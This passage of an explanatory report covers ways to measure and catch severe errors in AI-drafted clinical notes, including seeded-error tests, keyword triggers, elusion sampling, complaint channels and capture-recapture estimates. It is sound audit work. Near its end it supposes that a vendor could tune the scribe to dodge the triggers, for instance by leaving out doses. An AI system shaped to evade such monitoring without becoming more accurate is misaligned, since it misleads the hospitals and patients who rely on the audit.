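Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by planting errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and other radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* cites lower sensitivities, between 33% and 69%, for human readers checking reports on head scans for factual errors. These studies did not test the review of AI-drafted visit notes, and a spelling mistake is not a severe error, so the figures are only a rough guide.

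*CARE* (2026) tested how three clinicians reviewed AI-generated medical summaries. Documents were randomly assigned to appear with or without automatic warnings about omissions and hallucinations. With the warnings, the clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences. The warnings covered 56.7% of the true omissions and the clinicians found another 22.3%, leaving about a fifth undetected. The paper calls this evidence preliminary because there were only three clinicians and the documents came from benchmarks.

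Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* summarises a larger experiment on AI advice, reported in a 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice towards one, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Deliberately misleading advice is probably harder to resist than an ordinary mistake, so 49.4% is not an estimate of how often reviewers miss errors in routine drafts.

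Errors that survive routine use tend to be subtle. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in drafted replies to patients. The drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors instead of 0.69, but a larger share of the remaining errors were lapses in clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient when to seek further help.

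Evidence about lawyers' review mistakes comes mainly from known failures. The Law Gazette (2026) reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court cases with AI-invented content by 9 June 2026, including 1,115 in the United States and 59 in the UK. Nobody knows how many AI-drafted filings lawyers checked successfully, so the count cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. Most of the cases involve fabricated case law, which a court can look up. A real, plausible clause that is wrong for the contract is harder to spot and would not appear in such a database.

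### Why reviewers need the source

A reviewer who reads only the note can notice contradictions and implausible doses, but an invented statement may look normal. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of them recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one case the clinician said that an examination was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash.

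Omissions are even harder to notice. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the scribe leaves it out, the note still reads smoothly. To find the omission, the reviewer has to know what the patient said, preferably by listening to the recording, because an automatic transcript can contain the same mishearing as the note.

A clinician's own note of the visit is a poor substitute. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same team used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note.

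The same paper tested AI judges that had both the transcript and the note. When shown a flawed note and a correct version separately, the judges scored the flawed one lower in 79% to 94% of cases if it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% if it had omissions (guessing would achieve 50%). Detection improved when the AI listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the flawed notes.

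Human reviewers can work in the same order by writing down the drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up plans from the recording before they open the note. This should also make the draft less likely to sway them. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the readers' trust and introduced wrong ones later.

Reviewers also need the chart to catch some errors, such as a wrong date of birth or an old prescription that nobody mentioned during the visit. A law firm's reviewer needs the case file and the cited judgments. If the source no longer exists, the reviewer should record that no verdict was possible, because a pass would be counted as a clean review even though nobody could check the note.

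### The dispute over PDQI-9

Many evaluations of AI scribes use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which dates from 2012. Reviewers rate a note on nine qualities, including how accurate, thorough, organised and concise it is. In 2026, researchers at Suki argued in a white paper that this score can miss significant errors, such as invented doses and omitted diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook* reports that the researchers studied 84 paired notes from four specialties. Reviewers disagreed about what counts as a hallucination, and their accuracy ratings were unreliable.

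Suki sells an AI scribe to health systems and is exploring its own rubric, so it has a commercial interest in replacing the standard, PDQI-9. In a comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, notes from eleven AI scribe products scored lower than notes from eighteen human note-takers on every part of a modified PDQI-9, which gives vendors another reason to dislike it.

Other evidence supports the criticism, though. Fox and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which two raters scored 220 emergency department notes with PDQI-9. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) observes that such instruments tend to measure the quality of the whole note rather than its parts. A tidy, complete note with one tenfold overdose could still earn a good average. This doesn't show that Suki's replacement will be better,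 but it is a good reason to ask reviewers to mark separately, yes or no, whether a note contains a severe error.

### Measuring sensitivity with seeded errors

A hospital can plant severe errors in copies of notes, mix the copies into the audit and count how many of the errors its reviewers report. The copies must never enter a patient's record, and the planted errors do not count towards the AI system's error rate.

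Small tests give imprecise estimates of reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their sensitivity could still be as low as 49% at 95% confidence. If they catch 70 of 100, the lower limit is about 62%. With a sensitivity of 49%, a clean sample of 2,995 can't support an upper bound on the error rate below 0.2%. The sensitivity limit and the error-rate bound can each be wrong, so a hospital that wants 95% confidence in the combined claim should calculate each at 97.5%.

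Planting many errors at once undermines the test. If 100 of 1,100 notes contain a planted error, bad notes are about 90 times as common as usual, and reviewers may be more alert than in ordinary months. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months. At five planted errors a month, the hospital would need 20 months to reach 100.

The errors also have to be realistic. Obvious ones make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are, and convincing omissions are hard to create because the same fact can appear in several places in a note. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

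Seeding test cases is more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one raised detection of rare targets. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which matters less in an audit that confirms every positive.

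### Double review and adjudication

In a blinded double review, two experts judge the same note without seeing each other's verdict. If each notices 70% of severe errors and their misses are unrelated, together they notice 91%. In practice the gain is smaller, because both are likely to miss a subtle error.

Blinding matters because people defer to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI system than when it came from a person.

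Double review takes more readings than single review to reach the same upper bound on the error rate. With two reviewers whose combined sensitivity is 91%, the hospital needs 3,291 clean notes to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, which means 6,582 readings. With a single reviewer whose sensitivity is 70%, it needs 4,279. A hospital that knows its reviewers' sensitivity therefore does better to have more notes read once. Double review is worth the extra readings where a missed error would harm someone, or where the hospital wants to learn how its reviewers differ.

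Reviewers can differ a great deal, so the reported number of errors can depend heavily on whether one reviewer or two must confirm each error. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-generated hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. For the omissions that a rival method found, the averages were 3.32 and 0.68.

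In adjudication, a third expert settles such disagreements by consulting the source. The expert should not know who gave which verdict, and should also receive some undisputed notes. Fox and colleagues gave a physician 21 errors that their AI panel had accepted, mixed with nine that it had rejected, all without labels. The physician, who was one of the authors, judged 20 of the 21 accepted errors to be genuine, but also all nine rejected ones, which a test of the accepted errors alone would not have revealed.

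The panel had rejected candidate errors because its instructions were strict. When Fox and colleagues replaced one AI reviewer's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of 1,295 candidate errors that it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The effect may differ in size for human experts, but they also need a written definition of a severe error, with examples, before they start. Without one, an adjudicator who settles a disagreement between two experts only applies a third personal standard.

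### Reviewers with no stake in the result

The clinician who signed a note is a poor choice to audit it. They may miss an error again for the same reason they missed it the first time, such as a mistaken memory of the visit, and reporting it means admitting that they signed it. In the UC Davis pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 31 physicians judged 356 of the 7,545 notes from their own visits, so their verdicts do not show what another expert would have found.

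Vendors benefit from low error rates, and their choice of review method can affect the reported rate as much as their honesty does. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-generated notes, while clinicians judging without help found errors in 6.2%. A vendor could advertise either figure. A hospital should therefore choose the reviewers and write their instructions itself, and when it compares products, it should hide from reviewers which product produced each note. Outside experts can miss errors too, so they should receive the same seeded notes as everyone else.

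## What do keyword triggers find that a sample misses?

Even a flawless reviewer finds errors only in the notes they read. When the invented hospital group draws 1,000 of its 50,000 notes at random, an average of 49 of the 50 severe errors are in notes that no auditor reads. A trigger is a word, pattern or rule that a computer applies to every output, sending each match to review. Checking all 50,000 notes this way costs very little, so triggers can find dozens of errors that a sample would miss. But someone has to anticipate the kind of error, and most matches are false alarms.

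### How a trigger works on generated text

To check doses, a program searches the note for drug names, using a list that includes brand names. It picks out each drug's number, unit and frequency and converts them to a standard form, such as micrograms a day. It then looks up the usual limits for that drug and flags the note if the dose is outside them. For example, it would flag a note that lists 50 milligrams of the thyroid drug levothyroxine instead of 50 micrograms, because the dose is a thousand times too high. The reviewer receives the whole note with the passage marked.

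A rule that checks only the milligrams can miss dangerous doses. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and the same dose every day can kill them. The rule would pass "10 mg daily", so the table of limits has to cover frequency too.

| Rule | What the program checks | Typical false alarm | Similar error that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose outside its range | The dose against a table of limits | A high dose that a specialist chose on purpose | A wrong dose within the range |
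| Drug in the note but not in the chart | Drug names against the medication list and the day's prescriptions | A drug the patient buys without a prescription | A drug missing from the note |
| Left–right mismatch | The side in the note against the side on the referral | A patient with pain in both knees | The wrong side in both documents |
| Self-harm terms | The note against a list of words | "Denies suicidal thoughts" | A disclosure missing from the note |
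| Citation that does not resolve | Case names and numbers in a legal draft against a database of judgments | A judgment too recent for the database | A real case that does not support the argument |

The hospital reviews notes that contain a self-harm term because a mistake in them could do great harm, not because the term suggests an error. The other four rules flag conflicts between the output and another record. This is usually a better way to find AI errors than a list of suspicious words, because a language model can state a wrong dose in the same confident prose as a right one.

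### Errors that leave nothing to match

A rule that checks only the note cannot detect an omission, because there is no text to match. Software can find some omissions by also searching the transcript. If the patient said "allergic" and the note never mentions an allergy, the software flags the note. This works only for topics on the keyword list, and it fails if the same misheard word appears in both the transcript and the note.

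Fluent false statements are just as hard to catch. "Chest clear on both sides" is a normal sentence in a visit note, so no keyword or limit can reveal that nobody listened to the patient's chest. Comparing the note with another record sometimes exposes the error. For example, Fox and colleagues found physical examinations in AI-drafted notes of telephone consultations. A simple rule could flag every telephone visit whose note reports examination findings, but only after someone has noticed the problem and written the rule.

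A large language model can look for contradictions without a fixed list of words. In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had seven models check radiology reports in six steps. These included checking whether references to left and right, the measurements and the conclusion matched the rest of the report. The researchers warn that such a check can't detect findings the radiologist missed on the scan, because it uses only the text.

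### How many flags are right

Suppose the triggers in the invented hospital group flag 2,000 of the month's 50,000 notes, and these include 30 of the 50 severe errors. The triggers' sensitivity is 60% (30/50), and 1.5% of the flagged notes (30/2,000) contain a severe error. Reviewers read about 66 false alarms for every severe error they find, but 2,000 notes drawn at random would contain only about two severe errors. The 48,000 unflagged notes contain the other 20 severe errors, or one in every 2,400 notes.

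The share of flags that are correct falls when errors are rarer, as it does with reviewers' reports. Li and colleagues tested their method on 1,200 reports from a Beijing hospital, 900 of which contained errors that staff had already logged. On average, the six steps raised the share of errors the models found from 75% to 83%, and the share of flagged errors that were real from 80% to 88%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

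In practice, far fewer than three quarters of reports contain an error. Li and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen at lower error rates if the check flagged 75% of faulty reports and passed 91% of good ones. The last row of the table shows the result of their formula for the error rate in the hospital example.

| Reports with an error | Flags per 1,000 reports | Share of flags that are right |
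|---|---|---|
| 20% | 222 | 67.6% |
| 10% | 156 | 48.1% |
| 5% | 123 | 30.5% |
| 2% | 103 | 14.5% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 0.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, the check would flag about 4,500 of the hospital group's 50,000 notes and catch 37 or 38 severe errors.

A newer model might raise fewer false alarms, but a test with 300 error-free reports could not show that it raises few enough. Even if the model flagged none of them, by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate only about 7% of flags would be correct in the hospital example. Sensitivity may also be lower in live use than in the test, since somebody had already noticed every error in the test.

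Li and colleagues want a radiologist to judge every flag, and they warn that repeated false alarms can make people stop paying attention. A hospital should track how many flags its reviewers dismiss and how quickly. If reviewers start dismissing flags within seconds, they may be dismissing real errors that the triggers caught.

### The Global Trigger Tool in hospitals

Hospitals used triggers long before generative AI. The best-known set comes from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) traces the idea to 1974 and explains how the tool finds harm to patients in hospital records.

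Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten records at random from adult patients who have gone home or died. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, search each record separately for triggers, such as a dose of vitamin K or a blood-clotting test far above normal. When they find one, they read only the relevant passages to decide whether medical care harmed the patient. For example, an abnormal clotting test counts only if the patient bled.

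The reviewers then agree on a list of harmful events and how severe each one was. In the second stage, a physician questions them about the list and makes the final decision, without rereading the records. IHI limited reviewers to 20 minutes per record, however long the record is, because reviewers in early tests tended to pick short, easy records, which would have biased the sample.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared this method with two others on 795 patient records from three large US hospitals. The trigger tool found 354 harmful events. Software that searched discharge codes, the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, found 35. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, although all three hospitals had well-developed safety programmes.

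At one hospital, a separate team read the full records to establish which patients had been harmed. The trigger tool had identified 94.9% of those patients, discharge codes 5.8% and voluntary reports none.

The trigger tool may still miss serious events. American Medical News (2011) listed four deaths found by the trigger tool and four found by the discharge codes. Classen and colleagues give a combined total of 393 events, which is the sum of the three methods' counts. If this means no two methods found the same event, the trigger tool missed at least half of the deaths.

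The 94.9% figure also comes from trained people using a list of triggers, not from a computer applying the list alone. Reviewers counted any harm they came across, even if no trigger had pointed to it. The tool also looks for harm that has already happened, which tends to leave traces such as an antidote or a transfer to intensive care. A wrong sentence in a visit note may leave no such trace for months. Griffin and Resar exclude harm from omitted care as far as possible, but omissions are among the main concerns with AI-drafted notes.

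The Global Trigger Tool can measure a rate of harm because the hospital chooses records at random before anyone looks for triggers. *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* therefore treats the sampling and the structured review as more important than the accuracy of individual triggers. A hospital that reads only the notes its triggers match has no random sample, so it can't measure the rate this way.

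IHI's sample size of 20 records a month would not work for rare errors either. Classen and colleagues found harm in a third of admissions, so a sample that size usually contains several cases. If 1 in 1,000 notes had a severe error, a hospital that read 20 notes a month would come across one about every four years.

### How US brokers supervise correspondence

US brokerage firms have long combined word lists with random samples. Their regulator is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry. FINRA's rule *3110. Supervision* requires a qualified supervisor to review the firm's correspondence and document the review.

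Firms once had to review every letter about a securities transaction. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) explains that the growth of email made this difficult, and that since 1998 firms have been able to design their own procedures. The notice describes selecting messages by word list, by random percentage, or by a combination of the two. It sets no minimum percentage, but the amount reviewed must be reasonable for the firm's size and business. An employee's disciplinary record may warrant reviewing a larger share of that person's messages.

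The notice advises firms to keep their word lists confidential and to cover every language in which they do business. Firms should also exclude standard disclaimers from the search, because a footer that says the firm "does not guarantee" returns would otherwise flag every email. A firm need not read every match, but it should record why it left any unread. The notice also warns that word searches miss encrypted attachments and text inside images, and that employees can avoid the listed words.

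According to the notice, a firm that lacks confidence in its word list should consider adding a random review. But a firm cannot know whether its confidence is justified without a random sample of unflagged messages, so the sample should come first. Proofpoint, which sells software for this kind of supervision, recommends sampling both flagged and random messages, partly to find messages that the word list should have flagged.

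The notice predates the current Rule 3110, which took effect in December 2014 (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 14-10*). Firms remain responsible for how well their keyword lists work. Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) quotes FINRA's guidance that supervisors are responsible for any deficiency in the search criteria that makes the system's design unreasonable.

FINRA applies the same rules when firms use generative AI. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, keep logs, record which model version produced each output, and have people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. The logs could serve as a sampling frame, and the version record lets a firm retest its triggers after an update. But the report doesn't specify how many outputs to check or how to choose them.

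More of this checking may soon happen after publication. A supervisor must now approve each communication to more than 25 retail investors before its first use. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Amendments To Rule 2210* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let firms decide, based on risk, which kinds need prior approval. For the rest, firms would have to train staff, monitor communications and follow up. If FINRA adopts the proposal, a firm could send out AI-drafted marketing without prior approval and would depend much more on its triggers and samples to find mistakes.

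Word lists probably work better for reviewing brokers than for reviewing AI systems. A broker who promises a client guaranteed returns has to use words that the list can include. An AI system that misstates a fund's fee uses the same words as one that states it correctly, so the firm needs a rule that compares the figure with the fund's documents.

### Sampling what the triggers passed over

An elusion sample is a random sample of the outputs that no trigger flagged. The name comes from legal document review. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over all relevant documents from a collection of millions. Lawyers use search terms or software to divide the collection into documents that are probably relevant and a remainder that nobody plans to read. They then read a random sample of the remainder, and the share of relevant documents in it is the elusion rate.

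The method works the same way if a generative model sorts the documents, because the sample measures the result regardless of how the software reached it. If lawyers use the sample to improve the model's instructions, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. As in double review, the reviewers should not know how the model classified each document.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when errors are rare. In the invented hospital group, the triggers missed 20 severe errors in 48,000 unflagged notes. That is an elusion rate of only 0.042%, yet those 20 were 40% of all the severe errors. If the triggers had flagged 2,000 notes and caught no severe errors, the rate would still be only about 0.1%. The hospital group should convert the rate into a number of missed errors and compare it with the number that the triggers caught.

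If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged notes and can recognize every severe error, they have about a 66% chance of finding none. In that case, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is 0.3%, or 144 of the 48,000 notes. The triggers caught 30 errors, so they could have caught as few as 30 of 174, or 17%.

To show that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged notes contain a severe error, reviewers have to read about 2,995 of them and find none. A random sample from all notes would need to be the same size, because the size depends on the 0.1% limit and not on how the hospital selected the notes. Correcting for a finite batch lowers the number to about 2,900. The triggers therefore don't reduce the sample size, but they make it more likely that the sample contains no severe errors. With 20 severe errors left in the 48,000 unflagged notes, a sample of 2,995 has about a 28% chance of containing none, compared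 with about 5% for a sample from all 50,000.

If a sample of that size contains no severe errors, at most 48 remain among the unflagged notes. The triggers' sensitivity is then at least 30/78, or 38%, so nearly 3,000 reviews would not show that the triggers catch even half of the severe errors. A hospital that cannot read that many notes at once could read 250 unflagged notes a month and pool the results after a year, as long as the AI system and the triggers stay the same.

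### One estimate from flags and sample

Flagged and unflagged notes are two strata. If reviewers read every flagged note, the estimated number of severe errors is

errors found among flagged notes + (unflagged notes / unflagged notes reviewed) × errors found in the elusion sample

If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged notes, each error in this elusion sample counts as 48. If they find 30 severe errors among the flagged notes and one in the elusion sample, the estimate is 30 + 48 = 78. If they find none in the elusion sample, the estimate is 30, with an upper bound of 30 + 144 = 174.

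A hospital that already draws a random sample from all notes can remove the flagged notes and use the rest as the elusion sample. In a sample of 1,000, about 40 notes will be flagged, and reviewers read those anyway. The other 960 represent the 48,000 unflagged notes, so each counts as 50.

The table compares three ways for the invented group to use 3,000 reviews.

| Plan | Flagged notes read | Unflagged notes read | Severe errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
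|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all notes | about 120 | about 2,880 | 3 | 28 notes |
| Every flag and a small elusion sample | 2,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 31 notes |
| Best split for the estimate | 600 | 2,400 | 10 | 21 notes |

Reading all 2,000 flagged notes finds ten times as many severe errors as the random sample but estimates their rate slightly less precisely. The uncertainty comes from the 20 errors the triggers missed, and only the elusion sample provides information about those. The third plan gives the best estimate but leaves unread 1,400 flagged notes containing 21 severe errors. A hospital that can still correct its notes should read every flagged note and accept a less precise estimate. If it reads only some of them, it should choose them at random and weight them as in any other stratum.

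### Changing the triggers

A hospital needs separate figures for each rule to know which rules to change. Suppose the 2,000 flags in the example come from four rules and no note matches more than one. These figures are invented too.

| Rule | Flags | Severe errors caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose outside its range | 300 | 9 | 3.0% |
| Left–right mismatch | 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
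| Drug not in the chart | 900 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Self-harm terms | 550 | 3 | 0.5% |

The self-harm rule's flags are about 13 times as likely as unflagged notes to contain a severe error, even though the rule looks like the obvious one to drop. On average, 550 unflagged notes drawn at random would contain 0.2 severe errors. Before dropping the rule, it would be better to exclude phrases such as "denies suicidal thoughts", check some of the excluded notes against the recording, and see how many false alarms disappear. A rule should be dropped when its flags are no more likely than unflagged notes to contain a severe error, or when another rule catches the same errors with fewer flags. One month is too short for this decision, because a rule that catches an average of three errors a month will catch none in about one month in twenty.

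The same comparison helps when a hospital considers a looser rule. If wider search terms would add 4,000 flags and catch six more severe errors, reviewers would read 667 notes for each additional error. That is better than one in 2,400 but much worse than the current rule's one in 67. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the reviewers could do with the time.

FINRA fined a brokerage firm in the Raymond James group over how it maintained its keyword list, according to Behavox, a vendor of surveillance software. Over the years, the firm added and removed keywords only to reduce false alarms, and it never regularly tested whether the list worked. Deleting keywords makes the share of correct flags look better even while more bad messages get through. The firm would have needed to sample unflagged messages to notice this.

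New rules should come from errors that the current rules missed, whether they were found through an elusion sample, a complaint or a planted error. The hospital can write a rule for the missed error and run it on past notes to see how many it flags and whether it finds similar cases. A fair test uses later notes, because a rule will always catch the error it was written for.

A new rule can also distort the month's estimate. Suppose one severe error in the elusion sample leads to a rule that finds five more among the month's unflagged notes. The hospital should correct all six, but the estimate should count only the first, with its weight of 48. That weight already accounts for errors in the unflagged notes that weren't sampled, so adding the other five would count them twice.

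IHI revises its list as well. In the second edition of its tool, Griffin and Resar removed several triggers for surgical patients that had proved of little use. They say hospitals can continue their old series of results because the tool counts harmful events, not triggers. Similarly, the combined estimate from flags and an elusion sample is right on average whichever rules the hospital uses, provided reviewers notice the errors and the hospital draws the elusion sample from the notes those rules left unflagged. But the number of flags can double when someone adds a word to the list.

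An update to the AI system can break a rule without anyone noticing. If a new version of the scribe writes "two times a day" instead of "twice daily", a dose rule that recognises only the old wording will stop working. The hospital should keep a set of notes with known errors, have each new version produce notes in its own style, and plant the same errors in those notes to check that the rules still catch them. It should also withhold the exact rules from the vendor, for the same reason that brokers keep their word lists confidential. A vendor that knows the rules could adjust the scribe to avoid flags without making it more accurate, for instance by leaving out doses.

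## What do complaints add, and what do they leave out?

A complaint comes from someone who has run into an error and can tell that something is wrong, so unlike a trigger, it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the error. Organisations usually have several channels for complaints, and each tends to reveal different errors.

| Channel | Errors it tends to bring in | Errors it tends to leave out |
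|---|---|---|
| Feedback button in the software | Errors the user notices while reading the draft | Errors the user misses, or corrects without pressing the button |
| Staff incident report | Errors that caused harm or nearly did | Errors that embarrass the person who signed |
| Patient or client complaint | False statements about the person's own history or wishes | Technical errors, and errors in documents the person never reads |
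| Query from a downstream professional, such as a pharmacist | Wrong doses and instructions that nobody can carry out | Errors that look plausible |
| Report to a regulator | Serious harm, and patterns across many organisations | Errors that somebody caught in time |

The feedback button takes the least effort, but a thumbs-down without a reason may mean a wrong dose or a dislike of the style. A pharmacist's query is rarer and usually more useful, since the pharmacist is trained to spot a bad prescription and did not sign the note. Every report should include the output's identification number so that a reviewer can find the recording. All reports should go into one log, because otherwise an error that a nurse, a pharmacist and the patient each report may be counted as three.

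### Failures that nobody had listed

Suppose a patient of the invented hospital group reads "no known drug allergies" in her visit note, although she is allergic to penicillin. The recording shows that her husband, who came with her, said he himself had no allergies, and the scribe attributed his answer to her. A trigger for notes that don't mention allergies would not flag this one, because it does mention them, and nobody had thought of a rule for remarks by companions.

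A random sample could have caught the same failure, but probably would have missed it. If the failure affects five of the group's 50,000 monthly notes, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Patients who read their own notes, however, are each checking the note they know most about.

Drug regulators rely on spontaneous reports for the same reason. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a review of research on why health workers do not report, explains that these reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials miss. Many drug warnings begin when one clinician decides that an event might matter. The review adds that a reaction may never reach the national system even if a clinician recognises it.

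### Why complaint counts are not rates

The number of complaints depends on how many errors occur, how many of those people notice, and how many of the noticed errors they report. Suppose patients and staff notice 15 of the invented group's 50 severe errors and report six. If a newspaper story about AI scribes then doubles the share of noticed errors that people report, the group receives 12 complaints about the same 50 errors. Complaints can also stay at six while errors double, if staff have stopped reporting because nobody ever replied.

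Many of the people harmed never see the error, so they don't complain. A patient who gets the wrong dose may blame the illness, and a client whose contract lacks a clause may find out years later or not at all. To complain, those who do notice have to find the right form, explain what happened and perhaps argue with the person who signed off on the work. Publicity can increase the number of errors reported. The count of court cases with AI-invented citations has probably grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers now look for them.

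Drug safety has the best evidence on how much goes unreported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of adverse drug reactions people reported with the number found through closer monitoring. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, says under-reporting is "as high as 94%", although that figure is the median rather than the maximum.

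Even severe harms may go unreported. The same review cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At a single Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Because reporting rates vary this much, a hospital cannot use a rate from elsewhere to estimate how many problems occurred from the number of complaints it received.

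Problems can go unreported because people don't notice them, or because they notice but don't report them. In the survey *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38% of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. But of the 55 who had never reported one, 78% said they would have done so if they had noticed any. People who don't notice reactions would need to learn what to look for, and a shorter form would not help them. The same probably applies to clinicians who have never pressed an AI scribe's feedback button.

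Surveys of clinical AI tools have mostly asked how often users notice errors, not how often they report them. The UK general practitioners who found errors in their documentation may have reported all of them or none. The known court cases also don't show how often lawyers report a faulty citation to the vendor of their drafting tool. Calculating a reporting rate requires a count of reports and an independent count of errors, and organisations that use these tools rarely publish either.

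A hospital can calculate its own underreporting rate. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. For AI-drafted notes, the audit sample can replace the active study. If the invented group confirms 72 complaints about severe errors in a year and estimates from its audit that there were 600 such errors, then 88% went unreported. With 1,000 reviews a month, the audit estimate would have a standard error of about 120 even with the best split of reviews between high-risk and other notes, so the 88% is approximate.

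### From one complaint to a look-back

When a complaint turns out to be right, the same failure has probably affected other people too. A look-back searches past outputs for them. In the allergy case, with invented figures, it could go like this:

1. A reviewer confirms the error against the recording and describes the failure in general terms: the scribe attributed a companion's answer to the patient. The hospital saves the recording, the draft and the version number of the scribe before the vendor changes anything.
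2. An analyst writes a search rule, such as "at least three voices in the recording, and a note that denies any allergy". The rule has to find the original complaint, or it is wrong.
3. The hospital decides how far back to search, ideally to the date when the failure became possible. Here, that is an update six months ago. The rule matches 1,200 of the 300,000 notes since then.
4. Reviewers read a random 200 of the 1,200 and find the error in four.
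5. The analyst estimates the total. Four in 200 is 2%, so about 24 of the matching notes contain the error, with an upper bound of just over 50.
6. The hospital corrects the notes, informs the patients and adds the rule to its triggers.

The sample in the fourth step shows how big the problem is, but about 20 patients still have a false allergy record that nobody has found. Because their next doctor might prescribe penicillin, reviewers should read the other 1,000 notes. A sample alone is enough when a correction would no longer help anyone, or when the hospital only needs to decide whether to switch off a feature.

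The estimate covers only notes that match the rule. The scribe may also have attributed a companion's drugs or symptoms to the patient, and a recording of three people may register as two voices. The hospital can look for such cases in a random sample of visits that had a companion but did not match the rule. It should then count patients as well as notes, since one patient may have several affected notes. It should also check whether anyone copied the false statement into a referral or a later record, since correcting only the original note would leave those copies in use.

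### Estimating the errors that no channel found

The overlap between the errors found through two channels gives a rough idea of how many errors both have missed. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way ecologists count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

In the invented hospital group, triggers find 30 of a month's severe errors and complaints find six. Three errors are on both lists, so the hospital knows of 33. The triggers caught three of the six errors that people complained about, or half. If they caught half of all severe errors, the total is 60:

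N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 6 / 3 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each channel found, and m is the number that both found. With small numbers, this formula tends to give too high a total, and it gives none at all when m is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 31 × 7 / 4 − 1 ≈ 53

The true number is 50, so both estimates look good, but partly by luck. The next table shows how often each overlap would occur if the two channels were independent, and what the hospital would conclude from each overlap.

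| Errors found by both channels | Simple estimate | With Chapman's correction | Chance of this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 216 | under 1% |
| 1 | 180 | 108 | 3% |
| 2 | 90 | 71 | 13% |
| 3 | 60 | 53 | 29% |
| 4 | 45 | 42 | 33% |
| 5 | 36 | 35 | 18% |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 4% |

Chapman's estimate averages 50 errors over all these outcomes, but in a single month, one more or one fewer complaint in the overlap can change it by 10 or 20.

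### When the channels are not independent

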